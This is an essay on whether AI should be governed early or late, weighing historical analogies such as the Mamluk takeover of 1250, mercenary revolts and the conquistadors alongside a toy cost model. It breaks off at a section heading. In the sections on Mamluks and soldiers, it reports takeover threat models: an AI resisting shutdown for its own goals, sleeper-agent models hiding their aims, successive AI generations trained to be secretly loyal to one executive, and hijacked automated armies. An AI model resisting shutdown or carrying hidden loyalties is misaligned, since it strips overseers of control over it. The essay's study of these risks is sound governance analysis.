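# Historical analogies in the debate over how soon to govern AI

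## The question of timing, and how history is used to answer it

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions, treaties and company rules that determine how people build and use AI, and who controls it. People who agree that AI needs governing often disagree about when to start. Some want binding rules before the most powerful systems exist. Others would wait until the problems are visible and regulators know what they are regulating. Nobody can try both approaches and compare the results, so both camps often argue from history.

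Two historical comparisons support opposite answers about how soon to govern AI. From the ninth century, rulers in the Middle East bought young foreigners as slaves and trained them as soldiers. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, took power, and they held it until 1517, as Whittaker (2026) recounts in *How Enslaved Warriors Built an Empire and Defeated Mighty Invaders*. The essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* treats the purchase of these armies as an early attempt to solve what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to get a powerful agent to serve the ends its makers intend. On this view, people should settle who commands a new force before anyone depends on it. The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, observes that people living in 1500 could have done very little to prepare for controlling the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century, and he thinks people today are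 about as badly placed to plan the control of future AI.

The two comparisons are compatible as history. A ruler who hired an army knew what armed men could do, but once he relied on them, he had no way to make them obey. A planner in 1500 had the opposite problem, because his only obstacle was that he had no idea what a machine gun or a multinational company would be.

### What there is to time

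Governing AI involves several tasks, and the best time to start may differ between them. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, notes that people already use analogies for AI to justify particular models of control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees civilian nuclear programmes. Others have called for a moratorium on some AI research, much as scientists once called for a halt to some genetic engineering experiments. By 2023 the US government had issued an executive order on AI safety and restricted exports of the chips used to train advanced models.

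These measures need different things to work. A company can rewrite its own safety policy quickly, so it loses little by writing one early and getting it wrong. A treaty can take years to negotiate and is hard to amend, so there is reason to begin talks early but to be careful about what goes into the text. A licensing law has to define what needs a licence, and a regulator who guesses badly will license the wrong thing. Rules about who may give orders to an AI system and who may shut it down require less technical foresight than a licensing law, but they require leverage, meaning the ability of those who want rules to get them adopted and obeyed at a given time. Leverage can shrink while everyone waits for better information.

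### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. Somebody must know that the harm exists or is coming, and it must still be possible to change the technology. The Collingridge dilemma is that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

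Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that in 1908 people could easily have altered how cars were made and driven, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Collingridge called this the "prediction horn" of the dilemma. Today the harms are plain, but the car is very hard to change because so many other things have developed around it. He called this the "control horn".

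Mature technologies are hard to change partly for a technical reason, since altering one means altering the others that depend on it. There is also a political reason. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses the constituencies that gather around a product and have an interest in its continuing. At its extreme, this process leads to lock-in, where an early choice has become too costly or too well defended to reverse. Collingridge also thought that some technologies become hard to change faster than others. He looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. AI fits his criteria only in part. Its data centres are enormous and expensive, but a company can change the behaviour of a model it runs for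 customers without altering the data centre.

Writers on AI disagree about which stage of Collingridge's dilemma they are facing. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) puts AI at the late stage, arguing that the technology is in wide use and that strict regulation now would fall hardest on good uses such as scientific research, without removing the wasteful or malicious ones. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) places British policymakers at the early stage, where uncertainty about the technology's path tempts them to delay, and delay risks letting serious harm arrive before any protection exists. Some of this disagreement comes from looking at different systems. The chatbots that people use every day are well into the late stage, while an AI that could run a laboratory or an army without supervision would be in the early one.

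The dilemma describes a tendency, and its extreme version, that nobody can ever control a technology, is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites four decades in which industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Control came most easily where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, since new engines do not change the chemistry of exhaust gas. The article lists as harder cases newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an invention, and capabilities that are diffuse and badly defined. AI fits at least the last two descriptions. The article counts late control as a success only where the damage does not arrive as a sudden, irreversible collapse.

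Collingridge gave up on prediction but not on control. He recommended corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Croy has a good objection to this. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew it would need monitoring. A planner who can foresee nothing has no grounds for choosing the flexible path over any other. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Much therefore depends on how much anyone can foresee about AI, and the historical comparisons are partly a dispute about that.

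### Taking an analogy apart

A historical analogy is an argument that because a past episode resembles the present in some ways, it will also resemble it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example of a weak analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well be inhabited. The similarities were real, but the argument was weak because Reid did not know which of them, if any, had something to do with life.

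The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a remedy in the 1960s. In the first case, the features that both cases share should be causally connected to the feature that the arguer wants to carry over to the second, and the cases should not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia considers her causal condition slightly too strict, since a strong correlation is sometimes enough. Benjamin Franklin, for example, knew of a dozen properties that lightning shared with electricity, and from these he predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning, without knowing of a causal connection. But he could test his prediction, while people who argue about AI from the Mamluks have only a handful of episodes and can't run experiments, so they need to show a causal connection.

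An analogy about timing therefore has four parts: a past case, a claimed likeness to AI, a cause that operated then and supposedly operates again, and a lesson about when to act. In the Mamluk analogy, the likeness is that someone gives power to capable agents whose loyalty he cannot verify. The cause is that he loses leverage over them as he comes to depend on them, and the lesson is to set the terms before handing over power. In Hanson's analogy, the likeness is that people are trying to control something they have never seen. The cause is that people learn how to control systems from experience with working ones, and the lesson is to save most of the effort for later.

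Laying out the parts of an analogy shows which objections to it count. A difference between the two cases is a disanalogy only if it weakens the conclusion, and most differences do not. Mamluk soldiers rode horses, which has no bearing on a comparison with AI systems. They were also paid, which AI systems are not, and that difference might matter if rulers controlled their soldiers through pay.

The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended something similar to officials in 1986. As Donato (2024) describes their method in *A Framework for Foresight*, an official first lists what is known, unclear and presumed about the situation, then lists likenesses and differences for every analogy that comes up. May wanted at least three of each. Their model was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers took the comparison with Pearl Harbor seriously and dropped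 those with Suez and the Berlin blockade.

People most often skip the step from cause to timing. To learn from the Mamluks that rulers should have acted sooner, one has to believe that acting sooner would have worked, which can't be observed because it didn't happen. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports the same worry in that literature, that history has no direct counterfactuals and there was only one nuclear age.

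### A small decision model

Some arithmetic helps make the timing step precise. Suppose a danger from AI is real with probability p and would cause a loss L if nobody did anything. Rules that start now impose a burden K whether or not the danger is real, and they avert a fraction a of L if it is.

The alternative is to wait. Waiting helps only if warning comes in time, meaning that clear evidence of danger arrives while effective action is still possible. Call the chance of that w, supposing the danger is real. Society then adopts better-informed rules, which cost K′ and avert a share b. If the warning does not come in time, society bears the whole loss. The expected costs are:

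Acting now: K + pL(1 − a)

Waiting: pL(1 − wb) + pwK′

Acting now is therefore the cheaper choice when

pL(a − wb) > K − pwK′

The left side is the extra loss that early rules avert compared with late ones, and the right side is the extra amount that early rules cost. Waiting lowers the expected cost because society pays for late rules only if the danger turns out to be real and somebody spots it in time, whereas it pays for early rules regardless.

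The figures in this example are invented and carry no information about AI. Let p = 0.1, L = 1,000, K = K′ = 20, a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, so that early rules work half as well as informed ones. Acting now then has a total expected loss of 90. If warning in time is very likely, at w = 0.9, waiting has a much lower total expected loss of 47.8. At w = 0.1, waiting has a total expected loss of 94.2, slightly more than acting now. The two options are equal near w = 0.17.

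If the disaster is ten times as large, the tipping point rises from 0.17 to about 0.47. For still larger disasters it approaches 0.5, which is a divided by b, but never passes it. So on these figures, waiting is the better choice for a catastrophe of any size if warning in time is more likely than not. People who argue for early rules from the scale of the danger alone also need to show how likely such a warning is. People who argue for waiting need to show how well late rules would work, because if delay halves what they can achieve, so that b falls to 0.3, the tipping point doubles to about 0.36. Early rules must also impose a small enough burden to be worthwhile. If K rises from 20 to 30, acting now cannot be the better choice at any value of w.

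The model also allows only two choices, governing early or waiting, but real governments can partly combine them. Suppose a modest early measure, such as a duty to report accidents and admit outside testers, averts no harm by itself, costs 5, and raises w from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected cost then falls to 76, lower than with either strategy alone, so some early governance is worth having because it makes waiting safer.

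### Where the warning comes from

Economists have modeled this problem more fully, and their answers depend heavily on how society learns about the risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about them as time passes, and conclude that it is best to adopt the technology gradually. Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite result in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms by using AI in the real world, slowing adoption also delays those discoveries, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if society can reverse it.

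Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and assume that nobody can scale the technology back down. They find that the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on the technology's growth rate, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. That assumption of irreversibility matters a great deal. Climate economists have the same argument about carbon. According to the summary in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be right if scientists learn fast and the climate moves slowly, but with realistic figures the risk of irreversible change usually favours acting early.

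Early action also has an unknown, which is how productive safety research will be. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that splits its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research, under a regulator who must write the rules before learning how productive that research is. His scenario rests on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not on measurements. In this scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Doing safety research first and then resuming development cuts this to 8 per cent, but customers receive 13 per cent less value over five years. In the small model's terms, that is an a of nearly 0.9. The policy achieves these results only if safety research is productive enough, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured that.

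### What each comparison is a claim about

Someone who cites a historical case in this debate is in effect assigning a value to one, or sometimes two, of the quantities in the model.

| Quantity | Invented figure | What people claim from history |
|---|---|---|
| p, the chance that the danger is real | 0.1 | Low, because earlier alarms about automation came to nothing |
| L, the loss if nobody acts | 1,000 | High, because small forces have brought down whole empires |
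| K, the cost of acting now | 20 | High, because early rules crippled nuclear power; low, because biologists could loosen their early rules on genetic engineering |
| a, the share of the loss that early rules avert | 0.3 | Low, because nobody in 1500 could plan for later weapons; high, because the atomic bomb briefly opened the way to bold agreements |
| w, the chance of warning in time | 0.9 or 0.1 | High, because factories and steam engines showed their dangers as people used them; low, because armies seized power from employers who had come to depend on them |
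| K′ and b, the cost and effect of late rules | 20 and 0.6 | Costly and weak, because early choices about the internet hardened |

Armies are listed under w because a warning can fail to come in time in two ways. The evidence can arrive too late, or it can arrive early but reach someone who has already lost the means to act on it. A ruler surrounded by his own soldiers has plenty of evidence that soldiers are dangerous, but he may no longer be able to do anything about it. Hanson's remark about 1500 bears mainly on a. A person could fully accept it, agree that early rules for AI would be clumsy, and still want them now because he expects to be in the ruler's position later.

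## Hired and slave armies that seized power: the case for settling terms before dependence

A ruler looking to hire an army can bargain hard, because the soldiers know he can choose another captain, make do with the men he has, or sue for peace. If they win his war and he sends his own troops home to save money, he needs the hired men for his defence, and they can demand far more. The corresponding argument about AI is that governments and companies should settle who commands AI systems, and who can stop them, before giving those systems essential work.

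The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a story of this kind to political and business leaders at Davos in January 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). In it, Vortigern, a king of the Britons, brings over Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries win, notice that the country is rich and its people weak and divided, and take it for themselves. Harari calls the story "part myth, part history". In the oldest surviving version, by the sixth-century monk Gildas, the hired men complain about their rations before they break the treaty. Harari says leaders understand that a human mercenary may rebel, but hardly consider that an AI they bring in to fight a war could take power from them.

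### Why leverage runs out

The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests and not their own. A ruler (the principal) can't follow his soldiers (the agents) on campaign, so he can't tell whether a captain is avoiding battle out of prudence or to prolong his contract. Ordinary employers limit the problem by checking on people, paying for results, and suing or dismissing those who cheat. These methods all depend on someone stronger than the agent to enforce the contract, and a ruler whose only soldiers have broken their contract has nobody to send against them.

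Even a ruler who knew exactly what his soldiers wanted could face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Suppose a province yields 100 a year, and the soldiers guarding it would get all of that if they revolted and won, but nothing if they lost. They stay loyal for any wage above what a revolt is worth to them on average. While the ruler has other troops, a revolt has a 10% chance of success, so a wage of 11 is enough. After he disbands the others, the chance rises to 60% and he has to pay more than 60. The old contract for 11 doesn't help him, because no court can hold the soldiers to it.

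He could offer 61, but the soldiers have reason to doubt that he would keep paying it. When the war ends he will want to disperse them, which would bring q back down to 0.1 and let him cut their wage to 11 again. Soldiers who foresee this may revolt while they are still together, even though a peaceful deal would have left both sides better off.

Early terms protect an employer only if they keep limiting what the soldiers can do once he depends on them. A second army might do that, or control over recruits and supplies, but a promise of obedience doesn't. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments could lose control of AI, applies this reasoning to computing. It draws on research into why rulers both need and fear their armed forces, and notes that AI increases what a state can do while making it dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Rulers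 have often split their forces to make a seizure of power harder. The study considers the digital equivalent useful only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

### The Mamluk takeover of 1250

According to *al-Mamluk Takeover*, the Abbasid caliphs turned to slave soldiers because they wanted troops loyal only to them, and tribal allies were good at conquest but unreliable once there was an empire to govern. Dealers supplied boys from outside the Muslim world, preferably Turks, who were skilled horsemen. The boys spent ten to fifteen years learning warfare, administration and Arabic, and converted to Islam. Their master then freed them and granted them income from land. The system's terms kept them from founding dynasties, because their sons, as freeborn Muslims, could not become Mamluks, and the land went back to the state when its holder died.

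Al-Salih Ayyub, the Ayyubid sultan of Egypt in the 1240s, bought about a thousand Turkic boys because his relatives were plotting against him. He housed them on an island in the Nile, and they became the Bahriyya regiment. World History Encyclopedia's *Seventh Crusade* describes him as relying on this regiment and many other Turkish slave soldiers to enforce his will at home. By 1248, according to Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history*, slave soldiers had usurped most of the Ayyubid rulers' authority. They had also revived the army and the administration, which protected the state from the effects of weak sultans.

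Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army in June 1249. Al-Salih died on 22 November, before the decisive battles, although *al-Mamluk Takeover* describes him as still on his deathbed when his soldiers won them. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, concealed the death and ran the state with a few officials and the Mamluk commanders. The historian El-Merheb (2023), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, shows that the vizier and army commander, Fakhr al-Din, also saw a chance to take power. He tried, but died in the fighting early in 1250. El-Merheb contrasts Egypt's hereditary military families, who failed to repel the invasion, with the Mamluks, who beat the crusaders at Mansura in February. The Egyptians captured Louis in April.

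Al-Salih had distrusted his son and heir, Turanshah, and kept him far away at Hasankeyf, on the upper Tigris. The commander of the Bahriyya went to fetch him. Turanshah had slave soldiers of his own and, according to Foreign Exchanges, preferred them to his father's. He also threatened to purge the senior Mamluks. On 2 May 1250 a group of the Bahriyya killed him.

Turanshah and the Bahriyya had a commitment problem because neither side could guarantee its promises. If Turanshah had sworn to leave the officers alone, nothing would have made him keep his word once he had placed his own men around him. The officers could have sworn loyalty but would still have been able to kill him at any time, and they acted while they were the stronger side.

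Events also helped the Mamluks. In the second part of his study, El-Merheb (2024) argues that Louis's refusal to consider peace, and his stalling and discourtesy as a prisoner, gave them repeated chances to present themselves as Egypt's protectors. Turanshah also used the captive king to strengthen his own short reign. Because the takeover depended so much on a foreign invasion and a sudden succession, it is weak evidence that slave armies always end up ruling.

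The officers made Shajar al-Durr ruler and gave command of the army to one of their own, then installed a child of the old dynasty as sultan in name. By the late thirteenth century the Mamluks fully controlled their own recruitment. Only Mamluks could buy and train new slave soldiers, and only former slaves could reach the highest ranks, although some Mamluks broke this rule for their sons. Each new sultan replaced his predecessor's senior men with his own, much as Turanshah had tried to do. The army chose 47 sultans in 267 years, but no outsider had any say in who joined it.

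*al-Mamluk Takeover* concludes that the Ayyubids delegated power carelessly and took no precautions. Its own account of the training and the two inheritance rules contradicts this, because few rulers have set terms for their soldiers so early or in such detail. The terms worked for al-Salih, who set them and died in office with his regiment still loyal. But the soldiers were loyal to him personally, and he had made no arrangement to transfer that loyalty to an heir they did not know.

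The Ayyubids also had a warning. In 861 Turkish guards murdered the Abbasid caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years the troops deposed or killed several of his successors. Rulers went on buying slave soldiers for centuries because they needed the cavalry. If al-Salih had heeded the warning and bought none, Louis might well have taken Egypt. In the decision model's terms, the case suggests that the cost of early restraint, K, can be high, and that the share of the loss that early terms avert, a, depends on whether those terms outlast the person who wrote them.

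### Hired troops and owned troops

Other armies turned on their employers for reasons that partly depended on whether the employer had hired them or owned them.

| Force | Tie to the ruler | What led to the revolt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage's mercenaries, 241 BC | Hired, mostly foreign | After losing a war to Rome, Carthage tried to bargain down the back pay it owed them | Carthage won after more than three years of fighting |
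| Praetorian Guard, AD 193 | Salaried Roman troops | The emperor Pertinax tried to restore discipline | The guards killed him and auctioned the throne; Septimius Severus dismissed them within three months |
| Bahriyya, 1250 | Bought, then freed | Turanshah favoured his own men | The Mamluks ruled until 1517 |
| Catalan Company, 1311 | Hired foreigners | The Duke of Athens dismissed most of them with wages still owing | They killed him in battle and held his duchy for more than seventy years |
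| Francesco Sforza, 1450 | Hired captain | Milan's new republic depended on him against Venice, and he made a deal with Venice | He starved the city into accepting him as duke |
| Wagner Group, 2023 | Hired company | Russia's defence ministry ordered its fighters to sign contracts with the ministry | It called off its march on Moscow within about a day; its leader died in a plane crash two months later |

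In every case but Sforza's, the revolt came when the employer tried to reduce the soldiers' pay, numbers or independence. This fits the arithmetic of the 61 and the 11. An employer who means to regain control later has to plan for the day he tries, because that is when the soldiers have most to lose by waiting. If he settles early how the arrangement will end and who will hold the means to end it, he avoids negotiating those terms with soldiers who are armed and already angry.

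Mercenary companies had their own officers, other possible customers, and often a home to go back to. They could threaten to leave or change sides, and most of their quarrels were over money. Slave soldiers had no other career and nowhere to go, so an unpaid wage mattered less to them than the death of their master. They also lived at the centre of government, so they could capture it with little fighting. The Praetorians were neither foreigners nor slaves, but they had the same access to the palace. A government that rents AI from a company is more like Milan with Sforza, since the supplier has interests of its own. Harari similarly says that imported AI will probably be loyal to a corporation or government abroad. Some suppliers of force have become governments themselves, as the East India Company did in India. A state that trains its own military AI is closer to al-Salih's position.

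Three of the employers in the table, Carthage, Severus and the Russian government, regained control after a revolt had begun. Each had other troops or could raise them.

### Machiavelli and the historians of contract armies

The best-known case against hired soldiers is in chapter 12 of *The Prince*, which Niccolò Machiavelli wrote around 1513 after years as an official of the Florentine republic. He argues that a mercenary captain who lacks ability will lose your war, while an able one will seek power for himself, either by turning on you or by acting against your wishes. His example is Sforza, who deceived the Milanese and became their prince. Part of this argument carries over easily to AI, since it implies that a more capable agent is more dangerous.

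The historian Alexander Lee explains how Florence got into this position in *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries*, published by Engelsberg Ideas. By about 1500 the city relied almost entirely on mercenaries. Captains who knew this changed sides or refused to fight until they were paid more, and some agreed with the enemy to avoid battle. Machiavelli wanted to replace them with a citizen militia, but Florence could not raise enough men quickly enough to do without professionals. His other remedy was to kill any captain who came under suspicion. In 1499 he was present when Florence executed the mercenary general Paolo Vitelli without any evidence of wrongdoing.

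McFate (2019), a former military contractor, argues in *Mercenaries and War*, a US National Defense University study, that Machiavelli's reputation on this subject is undeserved. He thinks Florence suffered because it managed its mercenaries badly. Ten of its captains defected in 1505, during a war against the weaker city of Pisa. Machiavelli's militia lost to professional troops in 1512, and the republic fell. Europe continued to fight its wars mainly with mercenaries for another two centuries. McFate also points to loyal mercenaries, such as the Norse guards who protected Byzantine emperors from the tenth century to the fifteenth, and the English captain John Hawkwood, who served Florence for more than twenty years and has a monument in its cathedral.

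Lee writes in Engelsberg Ideas that Florence won Hawkwood over by bribing him to abandon the pope, and that when peace left him without work, he ravaged the countryside until the city renewed his contract at higher pay. This is compatible with the account of him as loyal, because Florence had learned that he would attack if it stopped paying. Siena got less for its money. McFate counts 37 occasions between 1342 and 1399 when the city had to pay mercenaries to leave it alone.

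McFate has a good case that hired soldiers were often better than the alternative. This answers Machiavelli's advice but not his point about dependence, which Siena's payments support. McFate's account of later centuries is a more serious challenge to the argument for acting early. After the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, European rulers gradually replaced hired regiments with their own standing armies and eventually outlawed mercenaries. They had depended on mercenaries for generations, but they regained leverage once they had the tax revenue to build a substitute.

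The change from mercenaries to standing armies took about two centuries, and the city-states and noble families that could not afford standing armies lost out to those that could. By McFate's account, the Thirty Years' War killed nearly a third of the people living in what are now Germany and the Czech Republic, and rogue mercenary units were to blame for much of this. For AI, this history is evidence against the claim that dependence is permanent, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects to be among the smaller powers or who thinks a single failure could be final.

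### Which writers on AI draw a lesson about timing

Few of the people who use these cases say when to act. *al-Mamluk Takeover* draws the lesson that loyalty at the start does not guarantee loyalty later and that people should delegate with care, but it sets no deadline. Harari's story about Vortigern is also a lesson about risk. At Davos he did give a deadline, saying that in ten years it would be too late for countries to decide whether AI systems should function as legal persons in markets, courts and churches. But his evidence was social media, where he thinks countries should have acted against bots a decade ago, and he never connected the deadline to the mercenaries.

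*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a lesson about time from a coup by a regular army. In March 1973 the coalition of Chile's president, Salvador Allende, won 44 per cent of the vote, up from 36 per cent in 1970. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him. The paper uses the coup to illustrate how an established government can lose control quickly and irreversibly, and warns that an AI takeover might leave little time for preparation. But Allende had some warning, because an armoured regiment had tried and failed to topple him that June. More notice would not have given him the force he needed to stop the rest of the army.

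The clearest statement about timing is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help someone seize power, so preparation has to start now. The report is mostly about people using AI to take over a state, and only secondarily about AI acting for itself, so its main scenario is closer to Sforza's takeover than to a machine rebellion.

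### How far an AI system resembles a soldier

The Varangians and other loyal forces show that dependence alone does not cause revolt, and a list of famous mutinies leaves out the contracts that ended quietly. The soldiers who did revolt had familiar human grievances. The Catalans wanted their wages, and the Bahriyya feared for their careers and perhaps their lives. An AI system has no family to feed and is owed no wages. If grievances caused most military revolts, revolt should be much rarer without them.

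*al-Mamluk Takeover* replies by comparing the Bahriyya's fear of a purge with an AI's reason to resist being shut down. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better at it if it keeps running, so it could resist shutdown without resenting anyone. This preserves the analogy but weakens it, because the Bahriyya's motive is documented, whereas the AI's is inferred from a theory about how goal-directed systems behave. Forethought's answer is simpler. The people who run AI companies, ministries and armies have the usual human ambitions, and an AI that faithfully serves one of them could do what the Bahriyya did.

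A bigger difference is that al-Salih could not examine a soldier's mind, whereas a developer can test a model in thousands of simulated situations, study its internal workings, retrain it, or restore an earlier version. In the analogy, employers lose leverage as they come to depend on their agents, but an employer who can change those agents' loyalties overnight need not lose it.

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that inspection will be enough. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, but expected more advanced AI to be much better at it. Outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data. The power to switch a system off and retrain it is also less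 useful to a hospital network or an air force that cannot run for a day without it.

The closest parallel with the Mamluks is in recruitment. Forethought describes a company whose chief executive has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next, until these systems end up in military equipment. Even a careful audit by the army could miss the problem, because the systems would have had ample opportunity to prepare for the tests. On this argument for early action, outsiders need the right to inspect how AI systems are trained before AI systems do most of the training and checking of their successors. By the late thirteenth century, nobody in Egypt outside the Mamluks had any such right.

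AI can also be copied, which has mixed effects. Al-Salih needed years to train a thousand boys, and any rival could count them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if each were as efficient as a human brain. A hidden fault in the original would be in every copy, and copies of one model might act together without the risky conversations that human plotters need. But a tester who finds the fault in one copy has found it in all of them, and one correction can go to every machine. Buying from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends for military AI, reduces the danger from a shared fault, much as dividing an army once limited the danger from its soldiers, but it leaves more systems to check.

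Some people would add that the Mamluk takeover turned out well. In 1260 the Mamluks gave the Mongols their first major defeat, and they later drove the crusaders out of the Holy Land. Cairo became one of the largest and richest cities of the medieval world. The historian Ibn Khaldun thought that God had sent the Mamluks to rescue Islam, although a Mamluk sultan had made him a judge in Cairo. *al-Mamluk Takeover* itself calls the failure a "civilizational upgrade", with some irony.

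This is a fair objection to treating every loss of control as a disaster, but the Mamluks had reasons to look after Egypt that an AI or its owner might not have. They needed peasants to farm the land that gave them their income, and merchants to keep the slave trade open. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without a coup, argues that states serve human needs largely because they depend on people for labour, taxes and military service. A ruler who got all of these from machines would have much less reason to keep his subjects prosperous.

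### Soldiers who refuse orders

Soldiers' ability to disobey a ruler can also protect the public, because they can refuse to use force against it. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that the possibility of an uprising or a coup restrains the worst abuses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a human operator can control only one drone, works at human speed, and may refuse an unethical order. Autonomous weapons remove all of these limits.

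In 2014, before today's AI systems existed, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to use it against their own government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a totally loyal automated army and police force. It adds that someone else could take over such a force through cyber-warfare or through instructions that insiders had planted in its AI systems.

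How much protection would disappear depends on why soldiers refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side and avoid killing their comrades. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes true, so a small part of an army can take over a country even when most of the troops oppose the coup. On this account, refusal depends as much on who soldiers expect to win as on their conscience. This protection failed in Chile in 1973.

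Davidson thinks the check is strong in the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. Automating the military would therefore remove more protection there than elsewhere. It would also reduce the share of the force needed for a coup. A tenth would be enough if it were secretly loyal to one person and the rest had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

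Although the Mamluk case on its own supports making AI systems as obedient as possible, research on coups suggests that perfect obedience to one person is itself the danger. Forethought would therefore want autonomous military systems to refuse some orders, even when a leader insists that they are legal. But a machine that can refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one, and commanders may not trust it to tell the difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether systems that control dangerous weapons can permit such disobedience at all. It suggests that countries might do well to insist that their adversaries keep humans in command, since even an enemy's officers have some compassion.

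Forethought's other proposals do not rely on AI to judge what is legal. It proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should write limits on use into their contracts with AI companies. Such limits were also at issue in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove some of these safeguards on the way to taking power, though he could not remove all of them alone.

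Davidson says it might be entirely legal under current US law to program robot soldiers simply to follow the president's orders. Congress could change the law before the military deploys such soldiers in large numbers. If it waits, it will have to impose limits on a president who already commands them.

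## Conquest by small forces: the case that control can be lost quickly

Al-Salih's slave soldiers served him for years before they took power from his son, but the rulers of Mexico and Peru lost their empires to newly arrived strangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that an AI could take over in much the same way.

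Kokotajlo was answering a common objection, which he described in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. The objection is that a dangerous AI would start in a laboratory with very little money or equipment, so it would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. Kokotajlo thinks people who say this misunderstand how conquest works. His three commanders began with tiny forces, knew little about the places they attacked, and had to fight their own countrymen as well. Their weapons were better than their enemies', but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour.

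| Campaign | Invaders | Local support | Early success | What took longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico | About 500 on landing in 1519, about 1,000 in 1521 | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final siege | The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521 | The last Maya kingdom fell in 1697 |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru | 168 soldiers in 1532 | Inca factions, and subject peoples such as the Cañari | He seized the emperor in November 1532 and the capital, Cuzco, a year later | The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572 |
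| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 Europeans | Local enemies of the rulers he attacked | He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 | He failed at Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515 |
| East India Company in Bengal | About 3,000 in 1757, most of them Indian | The enemy's own commander | It installed a new ruler within days | It annexed its last major rival, the Sikh state, in 1849 |

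The troop numbers for the first three campaigns come from Kokotajlo, who took them from Wikipedia. He overstates Albuquerque's success when he says that by 1513 Albuquerque had carried out a plan to control Indian Ocean trade. Albuquerque never captured Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, so merchants could still ship spices to Egypt by the old route.

### How a small force grows

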